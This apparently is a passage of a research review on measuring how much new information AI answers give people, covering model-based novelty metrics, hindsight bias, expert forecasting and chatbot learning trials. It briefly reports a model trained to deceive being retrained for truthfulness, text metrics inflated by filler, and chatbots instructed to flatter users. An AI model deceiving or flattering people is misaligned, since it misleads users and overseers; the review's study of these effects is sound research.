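When the reviews kept their original wording, GPT-4's scored as well as the human ones without conditioning on the abstract. Conditioning on it put the human reviews ahead, as we would expect if GPT-4 had earned much of its score by repeating the abstract. But in the last row, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 receive almost equal penalties, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the score reflects the style the two models share. The rewritten reviews are therefore the fairer test. With those, conditioning on the abstract raised the human reviews' standardized lead over GPT-4 from 0.14 to 0.36.

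The scores are still too noisy to grade a single review. The differences were roughly normally distributed with a standardized lead of 0.36, which implies that the human review would score higher in about 64% of comparisons. Also, no one rated the reviews in this experiment. Lu and colleagues assumed that people write better reviews than GPT-4 and that GPT-4 writes better ones than GPT-3.5, then showed that the scores reproduce that order.

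### What to subtract

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024), turned the difference of log probabilities into a metric called GEM, or GEM-S when it includes a synopsis. It compared these scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S, and 0.54 for GPT-4o when it was asked to grade the reviews directly.

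GPT-4o, the automated judge that agreed best with the instructor, did much worse on another test. The researchers replaced human conference reviews with reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts alone. GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM-S fell by 0.57.

A review's GEM-S score depends on what the researchers put in the synopsis. When the synopsis contained only the abstract, several large models scored above the average human reviewer. When Xu and colleagues added a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. They suggest this is probably because strong models collect the authors' own points, while people don't bother to repeat them.

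*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs no synopsis. A model splits a reference answer into statements and judges whether the text under test supports each one. It then repeats this with a reference answer to an unrelated task, and the metric subtracts the second level of support from the first. If a review supports six of ten statements about its own paper and two of ten about an unrelated paper, the difference in shares is 0.4. Across seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions, this metric was the hardest to inflate with tricks such as adding filler or exaggerating claims. Scores from AI judges matched human ratings most closely but were easier to manipulate.

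Subtracting an unrelated reference removes credit only for content that would fit any question. The advice to avoid coffee in the evening supports a reference answer about sleep but not one about taxes, so it would keep full credit no matter how many people already know it. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a related metric that tests whether two texts come from the same source. They warn that its protection against gaming can fail when writers add "shared but unhelpful overlap". Familiar advice that appears in every answer is an example of such overlap.

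### Asking the question without the source

A closed-book check is simpler and doesn't need a second reviewer. Researchers take a question and answer from a source, ask a strong model the question without giving it the source, and count how often its reply misses the content of that answer.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, used this check on question–answer pairs that a language model had written from 40 Korean conference sessions on medicine and finance. They built four versions of the collection, with and without two stages of cleaning, and graded 10,695 pairs in all. They had two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer every question and told them to say so if they did not know. Each model then graded the other's replies.

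A pair counted as "effectively novel" only if closed-book replies missed its core content and its answer was both grounded, meaning real content from the field rather than transcription noise, and factually correct. No closed-book reply would reproduce a garbled drug name or an invented statistic, so without the last two conditions every error would look like new knowledge. About 99.6% of pairs passed the grounding test, but the correctness test removed 1,029 pairs, almost a tenth of the total.

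Cleaning made little difference to how many pairs were effectively novel. Across versions, 35.6% to 36.9% of pairs were novel under the strict count, which requires both models to miss the content, and 54.2% to 56.1% under the lenient count, which requires only one to miss it. Yet six human experts rated the fully cleaned version 0.22 points higher than the uncleaned one on a five-point scale, so higher quality ratings did not mean more new knowledge.

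The strict figure may be slightly low. Two independent raters checked 60 pairs that the models had called incorrect, and one agreed with the models on only 39, the other on 47. The models were also judging correctness while their own knowledge was being tested, so true findings that contradict their training are at particular risk of being rejected. Another error may push the figure up: when a question has several good answers, a model can give a different one from the speaker's and be counted as having missed the content.

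*Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (Karch, Engel and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions instead. A model wrote questions about passages from three collections: 177 doctoral theses, Wikipedia articles on the same topics, and texts that a language model had generated from the thesis titles. Llama 3 70B answered each question four times with the passage and four times without it, so that the right option could appear in every position.

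| Collection | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral theses | 73.4% | 98.0% | 24.6 points |
| Wikipedia | 83.6% | 97.8% | 14.2 points |
| Model-generated text | 85.5% | 98.8% | 13.3 points |

Karch and colleagues convert these gaps into "information potential" scores of 0.229, 0.136 and 0.125. Their printed formula gives 0.34, 0.17 and 0.16 for the same percentages, so the gaps themselves are safer to use. Either way, the theses contain the most information that is new to the model.

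Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they inflate a model's score. If Llama could answer some questions without guessing and chose at random among four options on the rest, a score of 73.4% would mean that it could answer about 65% without guessing. It could also select a correct answer that it would never have produced unprompted.

The method also has no separate check that a passage is true. The prompt for the generated texts included a request for "facts and numbers", and any number the model made up would count as information that Llama lacked. This may partly explain why even text written by a language model produced a 13-point gap.

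### When the stand-in knows more than the user

Both approaches measure what is new to a model. That is the right test for choosing training data, which is what Karch and colleagues intend. When a person asked the question, the model is only a stand-in for the reader, and its training may cover much more than the reader knows.

Suppose a user gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that grapefruit juice interferes with a certain medicine, and the model gives it 0.9. If a correct answer convinces the user completely, the user's accuracy gain is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. Measured from the model's prior, the same answer is worth only 0.15 bits, so the check would treat a potentially important warning as already known. Better models make this problem worse. Karch and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the stronger of their two models, gave the theses a lower score than Llama did (0.211 compared with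 0.229).

The check fails almost completely when a model judges answers like its own. If we ask an assistant how to fall asleep faster, then ask the same model again without access to any sources, the two replies will largely match. The first answer would therefore count as containing nothing new. That is correct for a bad sleeper who already knows the usual advice, but not for a teenager who has never heard it. An answer could pass by drawing on a web search or the user's own files, which the model lacks on the second run. It could also pass by being obscure or false.

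Using a different model as the judge helps less than one might hope. In Shin and Kim's uncleaned collection, each model missed about 45% of the pairs and both missed 35.6%, so each model missed roughly four in five of the pairs the other missed. The models' knowledge probably overlaps heavily too.

A single reply does not show everything a model would say. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied people who label data for pay and may secretly copy from a chatbot. Their score rewards workers for agreeing with each other more than a sample of AI labels would predict. Accounting for one sample from a model reduced the agreement between that model's other samples and human labels but did not eliminate it. When the sample came from a different model, more agreement often remained. A closed-book check that asks only once can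 therefore count an answer as new even though the same model would have given it on another try.

Using a weaker model as the stand-in creates the opposite problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scored AI answers by how much each one helped a small model predict other models' answers to the same question. This is the GPPM gain, applied to answers instead of reviews. Using the score to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that had previously been trained to deceive recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the predicting model had only 135 million parameters.

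A weak predictor can thus be good enough to reward honesty, but a model that small lacks much of what ordinary adults know. If every answer advises against evening coffee and the small model gave that advice a low probability, each answer earns credit for helping to predict the others, just as Ann and Ben earned credit by always saying "good". A mid-sized model would not solve this, because a model's knowledge differs from a person's in which facts it includes as well as in how many.

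### Asking the model to play a layperson

A natural remedy is to tell the stand-in to answer like someone with no training in the subject. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shin and Kim tested such a prompt, so we can only reason about its effects.

Prompting the model to answer as a layperson would probably fix the crudest errors. A model playing a layperson might not mention the grapefruit interaction in its closed-book reply, so the warning would count as new. It should still mention coffee and regular bedtimes, so advice about those would count as old. The prompt would also stop the model from comparing an answer with its own best attempt at the same question, which is the main reason answers like its own look predictable.

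But the instruction doesn't remove any knowledge from the model. The model has to predict which facts a layperson lacks, and its output may omit things that most people know or include things that they don't. If the score uses log probabilities, the prompt may also raise the probability of simpler wording, so that a familiar fact in technical language looks informative. Lu and colleagues' results with the original reviews show how strongly style can affect such scores.

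There is also no single layperson to imitate. The bad sleeper and the teenager are both laypeople, so using one layperson role would give both of them the same score. To tell them apart, the stand-in needs information about the particular user, which would serve the same purpose as the synopsis in GSPPM. The conversation so far provides a little of this information, and some simulated users come with an explicit record of what they know.

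Researchers could check the role-play by asking real people the same questions before showing them any answer. If the people get the same questions right and wrong as the role-play does, it is a reasonable stand-in for that group. Otherwise, a prompt to play a less informed person may make every answer look more informative than it is.

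## Recording people's predictions before they see a finding

People who have just learned a fact tend to overestimate how much of it they already knew, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The easiest way to find out whether an answer was new to someone is to show it to them and then ask, but this bias makes answers look less informative than they were.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event had ended. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false ending.

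English-speaking students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised the probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Such a rise need not be a mistake, because a British victory is some evidence that the British had been in a strong position. Fischhoff therefore gave another 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not known the ending. A further 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not. After reading an AI answer,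 people who rate it on behalf of users may likewise overestimate how many users already knew what it says.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. One, with 890 people in its first study, again found the bias when people tried to ignore the ending. The other two failed, including one from 2025 that concluded the original experiment replicates poorly. But psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the doubt applies more to Fischhoff's historical and clinical stories than to the bias in general.

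Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, used ordinary facts, which are closer to what a chatbot supplies. About 320 people took part in three experiments with two-option questions from almanacs and encyclopedias. Fischhoff showed some of them the right answers and asked what probability they would have given each one without seeing it. In the second experiment, the probabilities this group reported averaged 0.65, compared with 0.55 for people who had not seen the answers.

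The overstatement was largest for the most surprising answers, so asking people afterwards understates novelty most when the answer is most novel. One question asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who had not seen the answer gave "Chinese", which is correct, an average probability of 0.13, but people who had seen it claimed they would have given it 0.32. If a reader is certain of the answer after seeing it, the accuracy gain is 2.9 bits using the first figure but only 1.6 bits using the second. Almost everyone knew how many dwarfs there are in *Snow White*, so people had little room to overstate what they had known.

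People showed the bias even when they had answered the questions earlier. When they misremembered their answers from an hour before, 72% of the errors made them look more knowledgeable. Warnings did not help either. In the last experiment, Fischhoff told one group about the bias, worked through an example and asked them to avoid it. The warned group claimed 0.63, compared with 0.62 for people who were not warned and 0.53 for people who had not seen the answers. Fischhoff's best advice was to ask yourself whether you would have believed the opposite, but he had no evidence that this works.

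These experiments measured the probabilities people claimed, and a question such as "Did this tell you anything new?" may work a little differently. Arnold (2007) found the same overstatement in every experiment in a series, but only the word puzzles made people feel they had known the answer all along. So a reader may overstate their prior knowledge when giving a number, even if the answer did not feel familiar. The direction of the error is fairly clear, but its size will depend on how researchers word the question.

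### Findings that seem obvious in either direction

In a 1949 review of research on American soldiers in the Second World War, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed statements that were each the opposite of what the researchers had found. Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* quotes three of them: better-educated men had more neurotic symptoms than less-educated men, men from the countryside were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and southerners coped better than northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands. Before telling readers that the statements were reversed, Lazarsfeld asked why anyone should spend so much money and effort to establish such obvious things.

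Southerners were no better than northerners at adjusting to the climate, so that finding is not quite an exact reversal. Lazarsfeld also picked the examples for effect and did not count how many readers believed them, so the list doesn't show how often people make this mistake. But it does show why finding a result obvious is poor evidence of having already known it. A reader who believed the false findings would have learned something from the true ones, and might have called those obvious too.

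### Academics predict fifteen results

Some social scientists now deal with this problem by asking people to predict results before they see them. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring one point for each pair. They compared 18 ways of motivating the workers, including piece rates, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. Nearly 10,000 people took part, about 550 for each way.

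DellaVigna and Pope then invited 314 academics, mainly behavioural economists and psychologists, to predict the results, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts. The academics saw the average scores for three treatments so that they could judge how strongly workers responded to pay. They then predicted the average scores for the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the full results until the forecasts were in.

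The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and missed them by 94 points on average, or about 5% of the typical score. Individual experts did much worse, and 96% of them were less accurate than the average of the whole group. Averaging even a few forecasts removed a lot of the error:

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| One expert | 169 points |
| Average of 5 experts | 114 points |
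| Average of 20 experts | 99 points |
| Average of all 208 experts | 94 points |

Full professors and highly cited researchers were no more accurate than their colleagues, and neither were people who had published on a treatment's topic or had used the same pool of workers. Students and online workers made larger errors than the experts, mostly because their guesses were consistently too low, but they ranked the treatments just as well. The online workers' average forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts'.

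DellaVigna and Pope anticipated that readers might say everyone knew expertise is overrated, so they asked the experts to predict how accurate various groups would be. The experts expected the 15 most-cited academics to do better than the rest, but that group did slightly worse. They also wrongly expected PhD students to do worse than academics. The finding was therefore new to the people best placed to know it already, which would be hard to show without the recorded predictions.

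In 2019 DellaVigna, Pope and the economist Eva Vivalt proposed in the journal *Science* that researchers routinely collect such forecasts. They argued that forecasts would help readers interpret results and help researchers choose what to test. Forecasts could also make null results easier to publish, because finding no effect is informative if experts had predicted a large one. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies for others to forecast, opened the following year. DellaVigna and Vivalt later analysed the 100 projects posted there up to 2024, which had drawn more than 50,000 forecasts. The average forecast was a good guide to a treatment's actual effect, but forecasters tended to overestimate effects.

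### How to ask for a prediction

A yes-or-no prediction leaves out how confident the person is, which is most of what a measure of novelty needs. Someone who is 51% sure of a claim and someone who is 99% sure will both say "yes". If an answer then convinces both of them that the claim is true, the first has an accuracy gain of 0.97 bits and the second only 0.01. To see this difference, researchers have to ask for probabilities, or for a range when the answer is a number.

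They also need a scoring rule that rewards people for stating what they really believe. Suppose a reader believes a claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, and the penalty is the distance between the probability they state and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The average penalty for stating 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but for stating 1 it is only 0.30, so the reader has an incentive to exaggerate. Squaring the distance removes that incentive. The average penalty for stating 0.7 is then 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is lower than for any other number, including 1, where it is still 0.30. The logarithmic score described earlier also makes the reader's true belief the best number to state.

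A similar rule works for ranges. If the range is meant to contain the true figure 80% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times any distance by which the truth falls outside it. Raising the top of the range by one unit always adds one point to the penalty, but it also subtracts ten points if the truth lies above the new top. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only while the forecaster thinks the truth has more than a 10% chance of being that high. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10% chance that the truth is above it and a 10% chance that the truth is below it.

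DellaVigna and Pope drew five experts at random and promised each of them $1,000 minus their average squared error divided by 200. An expert who missed every treatment by 100 points would have received $950, and one who missed every treatment by 200 points would have received $800. Under this rule, forecasters do best by stating the average score they expect. They decided against a prize for the most accurate forecasters because it might have encouraged risk-taking. Someone who agrees with the consensus rarely wins a contest, so an extreme guess can have a better chance of winning than an honest one.

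The size of the payment seems to matter less. Most of the online forecasters had a small chance of winning up to $100, but DellaVigna and Pope promised each member of one group up to $5 for accuracy, and that group's forecasts were no better. They varied how much people could earn, not whether the payment rule rewarded honesty, so the result does not show that any rule would work.

Paying people for correct predictions gives them a reason to look up the answer. Nobody could do this in the key-pressing task, because its results were unpublished, but a user can search for whether a food interferes with a medicine. The score would then reflect what the user can find in a minute rather than what they already knew. Researchers can prevent this by supervising people or limiting their time, or they can leave out the payment and accept less careful answers.

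Chat users rarely ask questions with a fixed list of possible answers, so free-text predictions would suit them better. Before reading the answer, the user writes down what they expect the assistant to say. Someone else then splits the answer into separate claims and checks which ones the user predicted. If a bad sleeper wrote "regular bedtime, dark room, no coffee, no phone", the usual advice would contain nothing new. If a teenager wrote only "no coffee", most of the same advice would count as new.

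Users have to finish their notes before they see the answer, and the person who checks the notes needs clear rules. Otherwise hindsight bias can return, because "something about light" may look like knowledge of screens and bedtime to someone who has just read the answer. People also write down less than they would recognise, so counting every missing claim as new tends to overstate how much they learned. Asking for probabilities can understate it, because the question reminds people of the claim.

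### Turning forecasts into a novelty score

Suppose a trial finds that a bedtime routine helps people fall asleep 20 minutes faster. Before seeing the result, three readers each divide their probability among four possibilities: no improvement, up to 10 minutes, 11 to 30 minutes, and more than 30 minutes. Each reader's novelty score is −log₂ of the probability they gave to 11 to 30 minutes, the correct range. This score equals the reader's gain in accuracy if they then accept the finding completely.

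| Forecast | Probability of 11 to 30 minutes | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who has tried the routine | 0.80 | 0.32 bits |
| Reader with no idea | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| Reader who doubts that it works | 0.10 | 3.32 bits |
| Average of the three forecasts | 0.38 | 1.38 bits |

The score measures how much a reader could learn from the finding, but the reader may learn less. If the doubter reads about the trial and raises the probability only from 0.10 to 0.40, the accuracy gain is 2.00 bits instead of 3.32. Measuring the actual gain requires asking readers for their probability again after they read the finding.

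The three readers' individual scores average 1.88 bits, but their combined forecast scores only 1.38. Combining forecasts before scoring them can never raise the score above the individual average, and it usually lowers it. The same happened in the key-pressing task, where the experts' average forecast beat almost every individual one. The results were therefore less new to the profession as a whole than to most of its members. Journal editors may care how new a result is to the profession, but an assistant usually answers one person at a time, so individual scores are the better model for judging its answers.

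Many surveys collect only a single number from each forecaster. Researchers can then use the distance between the result and the average forecast. DellaVigna and Pope argued on the economics site VoxEU that this distance indicates in which direction and how decisively a result departs from what researchers believed. Only one of the 15 treatments, one with very low pay, had a result more than 200 points from the experts' average forecast, so it was the most novel by this measure. But distance does not reflect how confident each forecaster was. If two people predict 20 minutes, one from experience and the other as a wild guess, and the finding is 20 minutes, the distance is zero for both, although the guesser has learned something.

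### How asking affects the person who answers

Making a prediction can change how someone reads. Lindsey Richland, Nate Kornell and Liche Sean Kao reported in 2009 that students who tried and failed to answer questions before reading a passage later remembered the correct answers better than students who were given more time to read instead. A user who has just guessed how much a routine helps will probably look for that number and pay less attention to the rest of the answer. Researchers who quiz people before they use an assistant may therefore credit the assistant with learning that the quiz helped produce.

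Researchers can have some people make predictions and others read the answer. Fischhoff's 1975 experiment similarly compared students who did not know an event's outcome with students who did. If people are assigned to the two groups at random, the predictions are a fair estimate of what the readers believed, on average, before they saw the answer. But an average cannot show that an answer told one reader nothing new and was useful to another.

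The way a question is asked can also give away part of the answer. In DellaVigna and Pope's survey, the experts made their forecasts on a slider running from 1,000 to 2,500 points, although scores could range from 0 to 3,500. A research assistant had used the real results to set the ends, following a rule that kept every treatment's average at least 200 points from either end. An expert who guessed the rule could have inferred that every average lay between 1,200 and 2,300. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) later tested several formats in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* and found that people made higher forecasts when the slider had wider bounds. The three results the experts saw at the start also helped them, so 0.77 is probably higher than the correlation they would have achieved unaided.

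Asking about a fact can itself give a hint. A user who has never connected grapefruit juice with medicine will become suspicious when asked how likely it is to interfere with a particular drug. The user may then say 0.5, and the warning will score only 1 bit. Researchers can weaken the hint by asking about several foods, most of them harmless, but this makes the survey longer. DellaVigna and Pope's experts took 21 minutes on average to make 15 forecasts and answer a few other questions. At that rate, predicting ten claims from one answer would take about 15 minutes, which is reasonable in a paid study but not in everyday use.

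Asking about some facts changes what the person knows. Before the question about grapefruit, the user had no probability for the claim because they had never thought of it. DellaVigna and Pope gave their experts a list of treatments and asked only how well each one had worked, so the forecasts can show that a result was surprising but not that the idea behind a treatment was new to the experts. For a chat user, the idea may be the most useful part of the answer. Free-text notes work better in this case. If the notes do not mention grapefruit, the warning counts as new, unless the user knew about it but didn't think to write it down.

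## Testing what people know before and after using a chatbot

Researchers can measure what people learned from a chatbot by asking them the same questions before and after they use it. But people may also change their answers for other reasons, such as thinking about the question in the meantime or guessing differently the second time. A before-and-after test therefore needs an estimate of how much the answers would have changed without the chatbot.

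The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, included such an estimate in a series of randomised trials. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They wanted to know whether chatbots misinform voters. In their survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to look up politics or current affairs in the run-up to the vote.

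### Two topics researched and two left alone

In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The true statements came from reports by UK think tanks with different political leanings. One was that housing asylum seekers costs the country more than £8 million a day. A false one was that the prison population had tripled in ten years.

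The researchers then randomly assigned each participant two of the four topics to research. Some participants used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and others a web search engine. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again, including those on the two topics they had not researched.

The two unresearched topics are controls. If people rate more boldly the second time, or get better at spotting false statements with practice, their ratings should change on all four topics. Only the additional change on the researched topics counts as an effect of the research. The table shows the calculation with invented ratings. Discernment is the average rating of the true statements minus the average rating of the false ones.

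| Topics | True statements | False statements | Discernment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researched | 4.6 to 5.0 | 3.6 to 3.4 | 1.0 to 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Not researched | 4.6 to 4.7 | 3.6 to 3.5 | 1.0 to 1.2 | +0.2 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the research with 0.6 points. Subtracting the change on the control topics leaves 0.4.

Luettgau and colleagues made the same comparison with a statistical model and estimated the effect of research at 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. These figures are on the model's own scale, not the seven-point scale. True statements scored 0.67 higher than false ones overall in the model, which corresponded to about one point in people's ratings, so research improved discernment by very roughly 0.4 of a point.

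The effect of research was 0.02 larger for chatbot users than for search users, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increased political knowledge to the same extent as search. The trial gives no sign that chatbots did worse, but the interval is too wide to establish that the two were equal. It extends on both sides beyond the range of −0.05 to 0.05, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. If the true difference were 0.13 and the average effect still 0.26, the effect of chatbots would be about two-thirds larger than that of search. If the difference were −0.09, the effect of search would be about 40% larger than that of chatbots.

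### New compared with what?

Whether the chatbots told people anything new depends on the baseline. Discernment clearly improved compared with topics that the same people did not research, but the trial found no additional gain over a web search. Voters who would otherwise have looked nothing up could therefore expect the full benefit of the research, while those who would have searched the web anyway could expect to save a little time. Chatbot users spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their two topics, compared with 19.8 minutes for search users.

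A separate trial with 1,711 people used GPT-4o with its default instructions as the baseline. Other participants talked to versions that the researchers had told either to flatter the user and defer to the user's stated opinions, or to argue for one side of the issue. These instructions made no detectable difference to discernment (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). A chatbot can agree with someone's opinion on immigration and still give the correct number of arrivals, so flattery need not reduce what people learn. The instructions for arguing one side also told the model to use only accurate information, so the trial didn't test a persuasive chatbot that was free to mislead.

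Web search has also become a less stable baseline, because search engines now show AI summaries above their results and chatbots search the web. More recent studies have had to remove the AI from search to keep it distinct from the chatbot. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked participants to add "-ai" to every Google query, which hides the summary, so their results apply to a kind of search that many people no longer use.

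### What the list of statements left out

The UK trials could only detect learning about the statements on the researchers' list. If someone spent ten minutes finding out how asylum appeals work, the trials would have missed it, because no statement was about appeals. Rating the statements beforehand may also have prompted people to look them up. The control topics can't correct for this, because nobody had the chance to look up the statements on those topics.

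Some answers in the key are also doubtful. The key marks as true the claim that renewables already provide half of the UK's energy, but they provide about half of its electricity, which is much less. A participant who learned this and lowered their rating would have lost marks. The key also marks as false the claim that some scientists have said lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some researchers have said this. Errors like these probably make the effect of research look smaller than it was for both chatbot and search users.

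Agreement ratings are also limited as a measure of knowledge because someone who already rated a true statement 7 can't raise that rating after learning a better reason to believe it. The change would be zero whether the chat only repeated familiar facts or supplied strong new evidence.

### Allowing for what people already knew

Tests with a maximum score have the same problem, which researchers call a ceiling effect. A person who gets 17 out of 18 questions right beforehand can gain one point at most. Many learning studies therefore report normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

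normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

The table shows four people taking an 18-question test.

| Person | Before | After | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Someone who took a course years ago | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Near-expert | 16 | 17 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Near-expert who slips once | 16 | 15 | −1 | −0.50 |

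The first three people have the same normalised gain, although the beginner learned the answers to six questions and the near-expert to only one. Normalised gain is a reasonable way to compare teaching methods across groups with different starting points, but raw gain more directly measures how much someone learned from an answer. Normalising also magnifies the effect of luck for people who start near the top. The near-expert could improve on only two questions and the beginner on twelve, so getting one fewer question right than before gives the near-expert −0.50 but would give the beginner only −0.08.

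If someone has a perfect score beforehand, the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers have to leave such people out or give them an arbitrary value. Leaving them out makes the average look better, because they are the most likely to have read only things they already knew.

In *Search+Chat*, a 2025 information retrieval conference paper, Yang, Urgo and colleagues used normalised gain in a study of 40 people from a university mailing list. Participants had up to 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half used a web search engine, and the other half used the same engine with a GPT-3.5 chatbot beside it. Everyone took the same 18-question test before the session, straight after it and a week later.

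| | Median normalised gain, search and chat | Median normalised gain, search only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 0.47 | 0.26 | .067 |
| One week later | 0.38 | 0.17 | .208 |

In Yang and colleagues' study, adding a chatbot seemed to help at first, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The groups' medians were 0.21 apart both then and a week later. Yang and colleagues describe the later difference as less pronounced and conclude that both groups retained similar amounts. The later comparison was statistically weaker, but with 20 people in each group, it can't show whether the advantage had faded.

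Both groups had also taken the test before and remembered it to some extent, so part of each gain may come from practice. No group took the test three times without studying, which would have shown how large that part was. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair in this respect, but it doesn't show how much either group learned from what it read.

### Shorter pre-tests, surprise tests and open lists

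Researchers have tried several ways to avoid ceiling and practice effects, and each has a drawback. Mittal and colleagues ran a field experiment in which people spent eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. They recruited people with moderate knowledge of the subject and dropped questions that most people in a pilot could already answer. These choices make learning easier to detect. But because the test left out much of what people already knew, its scores can't be used to estimate how much of an ordinary answer about nutrition is new to an ordinary user.

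The pre-test included only three of the test's 13 questions, to limit practice. The ChatGPT group started slightly ahead, averaging 1.64 correct answers to the Google group's 1.48. On the final test, the ChatGPT group scored 11.62 out of 17 and the Google group scored 12.86. The overall difference is only suggestive, with a *p*-value of .069 in a one-sided test.

The clearest difference was on a question, asked both before and after, about interpreting a nutrition label. Correct answers rose from 13 to 20 out of 21 in the Google group, but went from 9 to 8 out of 14 in the ChatGPT group. A possible reason, based on participants' diaries, is that ChatGPT explained labels but didn't show real ones, and some people looked for examples in their own kitchen cupboards. The ChatGPT group also did worse on a question comparing animal and plant protein, which 21% answered correctly, compared with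 57% of the Google group.

These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers made several of them, so one or two of the results could be due to chance. Dropout is a bigger concern, because only 14 of the 40 people who started with ChatGPT finished, compared with 21 of the 40 who started with Google. If the most motivated learners were more likely to leave one group than the other, the scores would differ even if people learned equally well from both tools.

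Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, avoided practice by using a surprise test. People wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles, using either the web or a small chatbot called Phi-3. About half an hour later, they answered questions on the same subjects from memory. The 29 web users got 50.6% right and the 27 chatbot users got 43.3%, which was not a significant difference.

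Web users scored 53% on their written answers and chatbot users scored 54%. Among web users, those who wrote better answers also remembered more, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among chatbot users the correlation was only 0.07, so their written answers alone would not have shown how much they had learned. Many participants copied text straight into their answers, so a chatbot user's answers may have reflected the chatbot's knowledge more than their own.

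Chatbot users who checked something on the web at least once remembered 51.2%, while those who never did remembered 29.8%. But participants chose whether to check, and people who check facts may remember more anyway. Because the test was a surprise, the researchers also had no measure of what people had known beforehand. Instead, they asked participants to rate their prior knowledge after answering each question, when hindsight bias could already have affected the ratings.

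Letting people use notes during a test creates a similar difficulty. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 students write an essay, spend ten minutes learning about its topic with ChatGPT or Google, and then write it again with their notes open. Outcomes were not broadly better with ChatGPT. With notes, students could concentrate on explaining the topic, but their essays don't show what they would have known without the notes.

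In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or making students wear uniforms. The participants then researched the proposal with a search engine or a chatbot and listed arguments again. The study used these lists instead of a quiz to avoid influencing what people looked up. On average, chatbot users added 2.77 arguments they had not listed before and search users added 2.58, but the difference was not significant.

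The researchers had planned to subtract the number of arguments in the first list from the number in the second, but gave this up because most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments. Counting only the arguments missing from the first list avoids that problem, but people may already have known some of them. Someone who wrote "plastic waste" at first may write "it costs more than tap water" when asked again, without having learned either from the chatbot. A third group that made two lists with no research in between would have shown how many new arguments people give just because they are asked twice. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the 2.77 came from the chatbot.

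### When both groups see the same facts

Every study so far let people find their own information, so chatbot and search users may have read different things. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun separated the effect of the facts from the effect of how people receive them. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 people, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that participants learned about a topic with ChatGPT or Google, wrote advice for a friend based on what they had learned, and said how much they felt they had learned.

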